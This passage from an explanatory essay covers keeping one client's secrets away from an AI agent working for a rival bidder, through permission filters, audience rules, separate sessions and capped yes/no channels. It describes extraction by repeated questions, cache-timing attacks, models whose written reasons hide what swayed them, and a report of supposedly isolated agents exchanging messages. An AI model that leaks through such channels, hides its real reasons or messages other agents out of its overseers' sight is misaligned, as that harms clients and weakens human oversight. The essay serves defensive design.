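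Nearly 99% of the reasoning that the models wrote out did not mention later events, yet knowing those events still improved their forecasts. Models trained to reason step by step mentioned later events least but had the larger gap. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that compare two answers. Labelling one answer as new and the other as old shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by up to 30%, but its written justifications never mentioned the labels. The firm would therefore learn very little by asking the agent whether it used Alder's figure or by reading its reasons for recommending 41 million.

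### Which work is less exposed

Tasks that leave few choices appear safer. The short jokes were safe because each model had a default joke, and most models' essays were safe probably because the format determines so much of the content. In the grading experiment, an earlier grade lowered marks for code reviews by only about 0.05 points, and by roughly 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Converting Birch's accounts into another currency or checking that its columns add up should be safer still, because each has one right answer that anyone can verify without the agent.

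Even a short answer can be unsafe, since a single number, such as a recommended bid, can give Birch everything it would gain from the secret. Valuing a company involves many judgments, such as which past sales to compare it with and how much to allow for growth, and knowing the limit can slightly bias each one. An instruction to disregard the limit is least reliable for these judgments, which are also what Birch is paying for.

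### What developers ask of their models

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists standards of a good professional, which include handling entrusted information responsibly and not harming third parties on a client's behalf. It also lets businesses that deploy Claude instruct it to withhold certain facts, as long as Claude does not lie about them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people and keep a developer's confidential instructions from users.

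Most of this concerns disclosure, but the professional standard in the constitution is broad enough to cover use as well. Raising Birch's bid because of Alder's board minute would be hard to call responsible. Such a rule depends on the model being able to obey it, however, just as an instruction to a jury depends on the jurors being able to. Even if no sentence the model wrote visibly broke the rule, the figure in the minute could still shape its advice.

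An agent that finds Alder's papers in its context during the Birch job could instead withdraw, as some of the judges proposed doing. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges should perhaps withdraw even when they do not feel the excluded information influencing them. The agent would have to report the problem to the firm without telling Birch why it had stopped, because the reason could reveal that the firm also acts for a rival bidder.

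## Keeping confidential material out of retrieval and memory

A more reliable barrier keeps Alder's papers out of the model's context. Ordinary software checks permission before the model receives anything, so the firm no longer relies on the model to ignore what it has read.

This also makes the test of changing 40 to 50 much easier to apply. Unless Alder's limit is in the weights, it can influence a response only through the context. Let C(s, x) be the context that the software assembles for the Birch job when Alder's limit is s and everything else is x. Then

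if C(40, x) = C(50, x), then P(advice | 40, x) = P(advice | 50, x)

The firm can compare two pieces of text instead of collecting hundreds of answers. If the job has many steps, the software has to keep Alder's papers out of every step.

### From the document store to the context

Suppose someone at the firm saves Alder's board minute. Without a barrier, it could reach the Birch session in a few steps:

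1. The document store saves the minute with a list of the people who may open it.
2. Indexing software splits the minute into passages and adds them to a search index. Each passage has to keep the minute's permissions, or a search could return text from a file that the searcher cannot open.
3. The agent searches for "Cedar valuation", and the search engine ranks the passages by how well they match.
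4. A permission filter removes the passages that this session may not use.
5. The software places the remaining passages in the model's context.

Alder's minute would rank highly in that search, so keeping it from the agent depends on the filter applying the right permissions. Pereyra points out that an agent asked to review one contract decides for itself what to read and might pull 50 documents from the firm's system. If the agent uses an account that can open everything, the filter will allow all 50. The agent could instead use the permissions of the partner who assigned the work, but if she oversees both bids, like the bank executives who sit above the wall, the filter will still let it read Alder's minute while it works for Birch.

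### Filtering before search, after search or after the answer

A filter that runs before the search lets the engine rank only the passages the session may use. A filter that runs after the search removes forbidden passages once the engine has ranked everything. A filter on the answer removes secrets from the model's output after the model has read everything.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) compared several designs on 10,000 computer-generated histories of group conversations. Each design selected up to five remembered items to put in the context. For the test in the last column below, eight similar facts about other people were also candidates for those five places. The column shows how many of the items that were needed for the answer, and that the people present were allowed to see, reached the context.

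| Design | Contexts with a forbidden item | Needed items found |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 74.0% |
| Filter after search | 0% | 97.2% |
| Filter before search | 0% | 97.2% |

Filtering protected the secrets and also improved the search results, because forbidden items had been displacing permitted ones. On one type of question, unfiltered search found 97.4% of the needed items when there were no competing facts, but 61.6% when there were eight.

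Filtering after search did as well as filtering before it here only because the later filter started with the top 20 items, and there were only eight forbidden ones. If Alder's file contained 30 passages that matched "Cedar valuation" better than anything in Birch's file, a filter that took the top 20 and then removed Alder's would return nothing. Birch would get worse advice because Alder is a client, and someone who noticed the empty result might guess why. Changing 40 to 50 would not reveal this fault, but it would show up in a comparison with a run in which Alder had never hired the firm.

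Filtering before search can still leak a little information about the excluded documents. Liu ranked items with a standard method that gives more weight to words that few documents contain. If many of Alder's papers contain the word "earn-out", it counts for less in every search of the shared index, which could change the order of Birch's own papers. Removing this effect requires separate word statistics for each audience, which Liu's design does not provide. The firm would probably accept this small effect, although it breaks strict non-interference.

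A filter on the answer can be very good at stopping disclosure. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a second model each draft answer and information about what the task permitted. The second model could approve the draft, delete parts of it or replace it with a refusal. The share of cases in which answers disclosed a sensitive fact fell from 13.9% to zero with one memory system and from 11.1% to 0.3% with another. But such a filter would still approve a recommendation that Birch offer 41 million.

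### How Harvey and Intapp describe their walls

Vendors have begun selling these checks to law firms. In his March 2026 post for Harvey, Pereyra argues that access should be set by client matter, meaning one piece of work for one client. An agent working on a matter could open only that matter's documents, conversations and drafts. He wants this to be a hard security boundary rather than a tag on each file. The partner who oversees both bids would then have to open Birch's matter before giving the agent work for Birch, and the agent could not open Alder's papers even though she can.

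Pereyra thinks an AI product should copy its walls from the systems a firm already uses for conflict checks and documents, because a second set of rules would create gaps. A firm that records its walls in spreadsheets or email notices would first have to move them into software that other programs can read.

Pereyra also wants agents to fail closed, which means denying access whenever permission cannot be established. He says traditional document systems often allow the access and record it for someone to review later. That may be acceptable for a lawyer, who might immediately notice that she has opened the wrong file. An agent working through hundreds of documents should skip any doubtful one and report it. The drawback is that the agent may miss something useful. For example, if one of Birch's own valuations has no matter number, the agent cannot use it for Birch's advice.

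Most of the post describes what such a product should do. The claim that Harvey's product enforces barriers at every layer, from retrieval to output, appears only in the closing lines.

Intapp, which makes conflict-checking software, sells a product called Walls for AI. The company claims that the product applies one set of policies to people and AI agents across tools that include Harvey and Microsoft Copilot. It also claims that access rights update instantly in every connected system, that the product automatically reverses unauthorised changes, and that firms can see blocked attempts as they happen.

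Neither vendor supports these claims with test results. Automatic reversal also happens only after the unauthorised change. Pereyra notes that an agent can process hundreds of documents in minutes, so a short lapse could expose confidential material.

### Misfiled documents and stale permissions

A permission filter depends on accurate permissions. If someone saves Alder's board minute in Birch's folder, the filter will treat it as Birch's document and let the agent read it. The filter can't detect the mistake from the content alone.

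Pereyra warns of misfiled documents, takeover targets that share a name with an existing client, and references that lead to a restricted matter. He gives no actual case of an agent crossing a wall for any of these reasons. An agent that opens a misfiled document can't stop reading at the first line as a lawyer could, so the firm needs a procedure for discarding that session and starting again without the document.

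Permissions can also be out of date. Suppose the firm moves an analyst from Alder's team to Birch's on Monday morning and ends her access to Alder's papers. If the search index copies the permission list every night, an agent working for her could still find those papers on Monday afternoon. Even an instant update would not remove papers already loaded into a session she opened before the move.

Liu's design checks each item against a single snapshot of the permissions just before every call to the model. It takes a new snapshot if the software retries a failed call. If permissions change during a call, the change applies from the next call. The design also stops using a summary when the firm withdraws any record the summary was based on. These measures don't take back information the model has already used in an earlier answer.

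### The audience rule for memory

Memory is harder to divide than a document store because one conversation can involve several people and one record can be useful in many later conversations. Keeping a separate memory for every conversation is safe but wastes useful records. In the comparison above, this design found only 74% of the needed items.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, published in August, proposes that each record should carry its original audience. Let F be a remembered fact and Aud(F) the people present when the agent recorded it. Let C be the current turn of a conversation and V(C) the people present now. The agent may load F only if

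V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

The system loads a fact only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to the audience that heard it. If the system cannot tell who is present, anyone might be, so it loads only public information.

In the table below, the firm's agent has four records, and "yes" means that it may load the record in that conversation.

| Record and its audience | Firm and Alder | Firm and Birch | Firm, Alder and Birch | Unknown person present |
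|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder will pay up to 40 million (firm, Alder) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Birch wants to pay in cash (firm, Birch) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bids are due on 30 June (firm, Alder, Birch) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alder's published accounts (everyone) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent can use the bid deadline in a private call with Birch because Birch was at the meeting where it came up. It cannot use Alder's limit in a joint call, even though Alder is there. A record's wording also cannot change its audience. If someone at Birch told the agent to "share this with everyone", the agent would still load that record only for people who had been in that conversation.

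The rule has a serious gap for an advisory firm. Liu designed it for a personal assistant with one owner, who is part of every conversation and so belongs to every audience. If the firm's staff ask the agent to work on Birch's bid when nobody from Birch is present, the firm is the only viewer. The rule then lets the agent see Alder's limit, and the agent can recommend 41 million. The firm could close this gap by giving each client's team its own memory with its own owner, or by counting Birch as present whenever the agent works on Birch's behalf.

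Alder may also want to let someone else hear its limit, such as the bank lending it the money. In Liu's September version, an authorised person can grant one record to one additional audience, here the firm and the bank. The system checks each audience separately, and neither includes all three parties, so Alder's limit would stay out of a call with both Alder and the bank until someone granted it to them as a group.

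### Why the test found no leaks

Liu tested the rule in 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to extract private facts and conversations whose members the system could not identify. All the permitted facts and none of the forbidden ones entered the context. In all 16 cases where the evidence about who was present was unclear or inconsistent, the system used only public information.

The test counts a fact as forbidden when someone present was not in its audience, and the software excludes facts on the same basis, so the count has to be zero if the program applies the rule correctly. The result therefore shows that the code followed the rule in those scenarios, which is worth checking, but it doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. Similarly, the unfiltered system failed in all 79 scenarios because it included the forbidden facts by design.

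The September test was much larger but has the same limit. Its two main designs produced 200,000 contexts without a forbidden item. It was more informative about whether a search finds what people are entitled to see, which the rule does not guarantee.

Checking the answers alone would have shown far less of the danger. Most of the unfiltered contexts contained forbidden items, but among nearly 10,000 answers written from unfiltered memory, AI judges found only seven that gave a fact about the wrong person. With so few mistakes, Liu could not establish that filtering reduced them.

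The guarantee also depends on the system identifying people correctly. If it mistakes a Birch email address for an Alder one, it will give Birch the limit even though it applies the rule correctly. Every route into the context also has to apply the rule, including direct lookups that skip the search. In Liu's system, a direct lookup returns the same "not found" message whether a record is missing or forbidden, so Birch cannot learn from it whether a record about Alder exists.

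### Summaries that mix sources

An agent with a long memory often summarises it. Suppose it combines its notes into one entry on the sale of Cedar: "Two bidders, one limited to 40 million, the other paying cash. Bids due 30 June." Birch is allowed to know two of those facts, but the entry doesn't record which conversation each came from.

Liu encountered this problem in a store that linked facts about people and organisations. Its summaries could combine conversations that had different audiences, and they didn't record the source of each fact, so the software could not check each fact separately. Liu's August system withheld the summaries from everyone except the owner.

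The September version keeps more of them by tracking their sources. If the agent can separate the material, it writes one summary for each audience. If it cannot, the summary gets only the people who belong to every source's audience:

Aud(summary) = Aud(F₁) ∩ Aud(F₂) ∩ ...

The firm and Alder could both read a summary of the deadline and Alder's limit. If the summary also included Birch's wish to pay cash, only the firm could read it, and neither bidder could receive any part of it. The system doesn't create a summary if it can't trace every source. In a small test, this method kept all eight summaries available to the people entitled to them, whereas a ban on mixed summaries kept none of them available.

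Even a summary reserved for the firm is dangerous if staff can load it while preparing Birch's bid. The agent would then have Alder's limit in its context, no longer labeled as Alder's.

### Leaving all the memories in the context

Many assistants put a list of stored facts into every new context, without excluding any, and rely on the model to choose which to use. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with ten invented people, with an average of 147 personal facts each. The models had to write messages to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or a financial adviser. For example, a letter to the adviser should include the person's income but not their high blood pressure.

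The researchers had GPT-5 decide which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns. They counted only the facts on which all three viewpoints agreed. Another model then checked what each message revealed.

The main score is the share of facts forbidden in a task that a model revealed at least once in five attempts. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of the facts its messages needed. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% of the needed facts and revealed 69.1% of the forbidden ones. The models often identified a relevant subject but not which details to leave out.

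Small risks add up in this test. If a model reveals a fact with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing a confidential fact, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of revealing it at least once. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, rising to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. A firm's agent might write to clients hundreds of times a month, so a low failure rate per message would not be very reassuring. Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

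*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a memory from one part of someone's life would affect an answer about another, even if the answer gave away no secret. Each of 200 test cases paired 4 to 16 memories with a question that did not need some of them. A model failed a case if any of its three answers used a memory inappropriately. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

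They also tried loading only the memories most similar to the question. The strictest setting reduced average leakage from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. For the Birch job, this kind of filter would select the wrong documents, because Alder's limit is highly relevant to Birch's question and would be among the last items filtered out.

### Headings and training

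In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all memories in the context but grouped them under headings such as "Health" and "Finance". On the PersistBench cases, the best version reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, from about 56%. The models also became slightly better at using helpful memories. Grouping worked less well when a memory belonged under several headings.

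An agent could group its records under "Alder" and "Birch" in the same way. That might reduce careless mixing, but the headings would only label each fact's source, and the 40 million would still be in the context.

Training can do more. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the same model before training. This would help an assistant whose memories must stay available. But the firm would still rely on the model's judgement, and leaking even one fact in 20 would be serious if that fact were a bid limit.

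Training can also undo such restraint by accident. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,000 examples of office tasks in which the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative to be helpful. Every use of information in those examples was appropriate. The models' accuracy on unrelated privacy tests then fell by an average of 70.2% on one set of scenarios and 15% on CIMemories, relative to the original models. Training on the same tasks with an assistant that asked before looking through files reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%.

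Training on real customer-service chats had a similar effect, reducing two models' accuracy on the first privacy test by 17% and 19%, while training on school maths problems made hardly any difference. The customer-service models' scores on a standard safety test changed by 2% at most, so a firm that ran only that test would have missed the problem. An advisory firm that trained its agent on transcripts of helpful service could have the same problem. A permission filter outside the model would keep working, because it doesn't rely on the model to identify what is private.

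### Secrets spread across several records

Filters and audience rules normally check one item at a time, but some secrets may be revealed only when several items are combined. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and its booking code in another. A public directory in a later session shows that the code refers to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user is going to counselling there on that date, although no single session does.

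The paper's benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. Three AI checkers had to agree that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order. When the user later asked for something ordinary, such as a packing list, each system passed up to five records to the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need.

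A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the model's three answers linked the right person to the service, place and date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full history instead, and zero when it received no history. Every memory system also led to some disclosures with all the other models and settings tested.

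LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate partly because it delivered all the necessary details in only about 60% of trials. The lower rates therefore don't necessarily mean that a memory system protected the secret. A-Mem always delivered the details and had the highest rate. In 15 of its 40 disclosure cases, the model had kept the secret when it read the full history, so condensed records may sometimes make a connection easier to see than the original conversations do.

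To test how much these connections mattered, the researchers replaced the names and codes that linked records, and looked only at cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. The disclosure rate fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A check for sensitive values would have given the same result before and after the change, even though the risk was very different.

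Suppose three records about Alder's bid, which the firm calls Project Larch, end up in files that every team may search. They are a calendar entry listing Alder's finance director at a Larch meeting, a request for a loan of 25 million for Larch, and an email about the Larch client adding 15 million of its own cash. None of them contains Alder's limit, so a filter looking for it would pass all three, but an agent that reads them together can add the two amounts and infer that the limit is 40 million.

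The filter can't realistically check every combination of records, since 20 records can form more than a million. When it saves the first record, it also can't predict what later ones will reveal. Liu's audience rule would help if the people present were barred from at least one of the necessary records. It would not have helped in MemJoin, where the user was alone with the assistant and so could load everything.

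Masking personal details removed every disclosure with A-Mem, but the share of tasks the assistant completed fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Giving the model only one record also removed every disclosure, but completion fell to 13.2%. A stronger privacy instruction made almost no difference with A-Mem, though it roughly halved disclosures with MemGPT.

These results favour walls around whole matters. If the software excludes everything from Alder's matter, nobody has to decide whether a calendar entry is sensitive. But the firm also loses the use of harmless material, such as general research on Cedar's industry that it did for Alder and could have reused for Birch.

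### Context logs as evidence

Software that controls what enters a model's context can also record it. Liu's system saves the exact text just before it goes to the model, along with the source and audience of each remembered item and the reason for admitting it. Pereyra wants law firms to log every document an agent retrieves and every context it builds, so they can later prove what information the agent did not receive.

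Such a log could help a law firm, which bears the burden of proof when a former client challenges its wall. A complete log of the Birch sessions would show whether Alder's minute had ever been in them, so the firm would not have to rely, as KPMG did, on sworn statements from its staff.

The log has to record the final text, because a list of search results would omit anything that came from a cache or a stored summary. Even then, someone who searched the log for "40 million" would miss the three Larch records. The log also can't show what the model learned in training.

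Alder could not inspect the log, because it would contain Birch's confidential papers. An independent auditor could check it for both clients, much as the court in the *Young* case let an auditor inspect the accountants' computers. The firm would also have to keep the log out of the index that its agents search.

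## Separate sessions and copies that forget

A firm can choose how many sessions of a model to run and when to delete them. For example, it can start the same model twice, give Alder's board minute to one session and keep it from the other, then delete the session that read it. Nobody can do this with Reed, the lawyer who knows Alder's limit and joins Birch's firm. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) points out that after a negotiation ends, people cannot selectively erase what they learned.

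Deletion works because a model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next, as *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) explains. A firm that controls what the software loads therefore controls what information the model has in the next session, apart from anything it learned in training.

### One session per client

The simplest design gives each client its own sessions:

1. The firm starts a session with Birch's instructions and documents, and loads no memory from other clients' work.
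2. It gives the session its own scratch folder and tool accounts, which can reach only Birch's files.
3. The agent does the work and saves anything it will need later in Birch's own store.
4. The firm ends the session and discards the context. The next Birch session starts from Birch's store.

Separate sessions block the direct route from Alder's papers to the advice Birch receives. But each new session has to reread the client's papers, which takes time and computing, and somebody still has to assign every request to the right client.

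### A reader that answers only yes or no

Sometimes an outsider has a good reason to learn one fact from a confidential file. Suppose Cedar's owners will open their accounts only to bidders who can pay at least 30 million. Alder is willing to prove that it can, but doesn't want to reveal its limit. The firm starts a session that reads Alder's board minute and answers the owners' question. Ordinary software checks that the answer is "yes" or "no", passes it on and deletes the session. This lets out much less information than a clean room's specification does.

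*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent questions an isolated model and the software forces the reply into a set format. Unlike free text, a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list can carry only a limited amount of information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which deals with untrusted data rather than secrets, adds that somebody must fix the list in advance. If the isolated model could write its own list, it could put the secret there.

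For k questions with m possible answers each, the most that can get out is

k × log₂(m) bits

A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is enough to halve the possibilities. Suppose Cedar's owners may ask as many questions as they like, and Alder's limit is a multiple of 100 below 104,857,600. That leaves 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible values. Each time, the owners ask about the middle of the remaining range:

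| Is the limit at least... | Answer | Remaining range, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4 million? | No | 0 to 52.4 |
| 26.2 million? | Yes | 26.2 to 52.4 |
| 39.3 million? | Yes | 39.3 to 52.4 |
| 45.9 million? | No | 39.3 to 45.9 |
| 42.6 million? | No | 39.3 to 42.6 |
| 41.0 million? | No | 39.3 to 41.0 |
| 40.1 million? | No | 39.3 to 40.1 |

After 20 questions, the owners know that the limit is exactly 40 million. If the firm had stopped them after three, they would have narrowed it only to a range about 13 million wide. The firm therefore has to cap the number of questions.

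*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that limits how much an AI auditor can reveal about the private files it reads. The auditor may answer only true, false, unsure or error, and the data's owner sets the maximum number of questions. A limit of 40 questions, for example, lets out at most 80 bits, because each answer carries at most two. The auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a program and its data even from whoever operates the machine. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running.

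Eighty bits are far too few to copy a large program or a 256-bit encryption key, but Alder's limit can be specified in only 20. A questioner could find it with ten questions worded to use all four answers. The auditor also forgets everything between sessions, so it can't tell whether someone has used up one allowance and come back for another. The owner has to keep a running total outside the auditor and count people who might pool their answers as one questioner.

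A cap alone would not protect Alder from Birch. If Birch could ask whether Alder's limit was at least 41 million, it would learn from a single "no" that a bid of 41 million would win. The owner therefore has to approve the questions as well as count them. Response times can also reveal information, such as when the auditor takes longer because it has found a relevant file. Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this.

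To test the prototype, Rowstron treated the published code of 21 computer science papers as if it were private. Another AI agent asked the auditor whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, both verdicts were always "no". With the right paper, five of the 42 verdicts were not the expected "yes", but they looked correct when Rowstron checked them. Three other questions were about the code's general quality, which doesn't depend on the paper. Even so, 18 of those 63 verdicts changed when the paper did, and a one-word answer can hide how close a decision was.

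The test emulated the protected environment, or enclave, and sent the files to an outside model, Gemini 3 Pro. It therefore showed that the questioning can work, but did not test whether the hardware would keep the files secret.

### Going back to before the exposure

The third design deals with mistakes. Suppose the agent is halfway through Birch's valuation when it opens a misfiled copy of Alder's minute. A person who has read the minute can only try to ignore it, but the firm can return the agent to an earlier state:

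1. Before the agent opens each batch of documents, the software saves its context, working files, memory and tool settings.
2. When the agent or a checking program recognises Alder's minute, the software stops the session.
3. The software deletes everything the agent produced after the last save and restores the saved state.
4. Someone outside Birch's team removes the minute from the folder and handles any duty to notify Alder. The agent then carries on without it.

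The firm loses only the work done since the last save. But it has to restore everything that could carry the figure forward. According to *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), this may include databases and the state of connected applications as well as memories and files. If the agent had already emailed Birch a higher valuation, restoring its context would not unsend the email.

The instruction to go back can also leak confidential information. "Exclude document 17" is fairly safe, but "exclude document 17 and reconsider whether the bid is high enough" reveals what was in the minute. A supervisor who knows the limit could also rerun the clean session until it happened to recommend 41 million. The limit would then have determined which result was chosen, even though no run had access to it. The firm should therefore decide in advance how many runs it will make and which result it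 will use.

### Letting a buyer look before paying

Forgetting could also help people sell information. A buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once the buyer has seen it, the seller has little left to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) calls the buyer's inspection paradox.

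Rahaman and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI agents traded passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with prices and the full text of relevant passages. The buyer's agent considered up to three passages at a time, and the software erased any that the agent didn't buy. For comparison, other agents had to choose using only the titles of papers and sections.

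In a separate test of buying decisions, inspection made GPT-4 17% more likely to buy only the passage that was certain to answer the question, compared with 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5. In the full market, Llama 2 agents that bought without inspecting stopped getting better answers after spending about 50 credits. Agents that could inspect got better value, especially at higher spending. These models are now old, and GPT-4 judged the answers. More importantly for a barrier, Rahaman and colleagues assumed that the market enforced forgetting, and they did not test whether anything leaked.

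*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the same problem for an inventor seeking an investor. The invention is worth ω if the investor backs it, and the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of that value alone. Once the inventor reveals the invention, the investor can pay a price P and gain ω − P, or take the idea and gain ω. Taking it is always more profitable, so the inventor reveals nothing and earns α₀ω, while the investor earns nothing.

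Under an NDAI agreement, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything. With the gains split equally, the price is

P = ω × (1 + α₀) / 2

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 without it. The investor pays 70 and keeps 30, so each side is 30 better off than without a deal. By the main theorem, the inventor will then reveal everything if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the hardware is secure enough for the invention's value.

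Stephenson and colleagues also consider what happens when those assumptions fail. The parties can split the secret between enclaves run by different providers, so that several would have to collude to steal it. The secret is safe as long as the colluders' expected gain does not exceed the penalty they expect to pay. If the invention is worth more than that, the inventor reveals only part of it. Agents may also offer the wrong price, so the investor sets a maximum budget and the inventor's agent rejects low offers. In one example, where the best invention is worth 1, the investor still profits on average until pricing errors reach 0.6, compared with 0.4 without the budget limit.

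A reader that answers only fixed questions would reveal less, but Stephenson and colleagues argue that it would leave the buyer playing "20 questions". In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift confirms that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers that it has bought an elephant. An agent that sees the whole product is less likely to make this mistake. Even a narrow answer can be valuable. They argue that, during the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

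The paper contains no experiment, and its plan depends on agents knowing whether their surroundings are secure. Bottazzi and Park tested this in 2,000 simulated negotiations with ten models. A judge model scored how much of an invention the seller's agent revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the agent's instructions said it was not in a secure environment and 0.45 when they said it was. A passed attestation raised the 0.45 average only slightly, to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

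All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but a passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more, while GPT-4o revealed much less. None of the agents ran in an enclave, so the experiment tested only how they reacted to evidence. The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is worrying because anyone can write that an environment is secure. It would be safer for ordinary software to verify the attestation and release the secret only if it passes.

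Two papers propose similar go-betweens for more general uses. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes that the parties agree on a model, its permitted inputs and outputs, and where information may go. The model must also keep nothing afterwards, and privacy depends on the environment enforcing these rules. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models in secure hardware with extra protection for sensitive inputs.

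None of these schemes would let the firm use Alder's limit for Birch. Alder has not agreed to bargain with Birch, and a recommendation to bid 41 million would reveal the secret outside the enclave even if the firm then deleted everything inside it.

### What is left when the session ends

Ending Alder's session deletes its context, but the agent may have left finished reports in a shared folder or saved a database search for bids under 40 million. Logs may also contain the board minute itself. The firm can keep all of these in Alder's own area if it knows they exist.

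Notes meant to improve the agent's work are easier to overlook. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a research group and saves useful methods in a shared "playbook". When another user asks about the group's work, the agent could reveal one scientist's unpublished research. An advisory firm's agent might similarly save "buyers in Cedar's industry stop at about 40 million" as a general lesson. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a test case where an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on the first day. On the fourth day, a different session retrieves it and puts it in a report.

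An AI assistant may still reveal information that a user has deleted. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou told five commercial assistants invented personal details, deleted all the stored memory and chat history, and then asked about the details (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026). They chose unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. After ordinary conversations, direct questions produced leakage rates of 26.7% for ChatGPT, 23.8% for Copilot, 13.4% for Replika, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. Gemini's rate was 2.9% when the questions were less direct.

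Even before deletion, users could not see everything the assistants had kept. On average, specific questions uncovered 21 percentage points more of the details than appeared in the memory lists that users can view. The tests covered consumer products and used two invented users. Because they were run from the outside, they don't show where the details survived. A firm that buys an assistant should still test deletion instead of relying on a delete button or a memory list.

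Shared caches are harder for the firm to inspect because they often belong to the company that runs the model. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate values for each piece of text. That company can store these values and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text, which makes the response faster. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that a cache shared between customers matches prompts by content, regardless of who sent them. Someone could send a guess at the opening of another customer's prompt and infer from a fast reply that the guess was right.

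In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompt caching produced faster responses at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for completely new prompts, using 250 timings of each kind. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers of at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them, so the results are partly out of date.

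Gu and colleagues could not use the attack to reconstruct other people's prompts word by word, because they could not reliably detect one extra matching piece of text, and sending a guess puts that guess in the cache. They thought it might be easier to fill in the blank in a known template. If Alder's minute followed a standard form, for example, an attacker might need to guess only the price. Reusing a cache also doesn't change what the model writes when the text is the same, so it could disclose Alder's limit to someone timing the responses but would not push the agent's advice to Birch towards 41 million.

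Giving each user a separate cache prevents this leak between users. *CachePrune* (2026) instead proposes sharing only the parts of a prompt that are not sensitive. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic documented caches shared within a customer's organisation, which would keep Alder's text from other companies but not from other staff at the advisory firm. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company can set up separate organisations with the provider for groups that must not share information, so the firm could set up one for each client.

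Agents may also find unintended ways to communicate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages that July.

Finally, the firm can't delete its human staff's memories. A partner who reads the reports for both bidders may tell the Birch session to "test a slightly higher offer" without realising why it occurred to her. She can carry information between the bids even if the AI sessions share none. The firm needs different supervisors for Alder and Birch, with an ordinary ethical wall between them.

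### Does one copy's knowledge count against another?

Suppose Alder learns that the model advising Birch is the same one that read Alder's board minute. Alder could argue that knowledge from one session should be imputed to the other, as it is between lawyers in one firm. It could point out that both sessions use the same weights and work for the same firm, which earns both fees and controls every connection between them. Alder can't inspect those connections, and it wouldn't reassure anyone to deny an agent a share of the fee, as a firm does with a screened lawyer.

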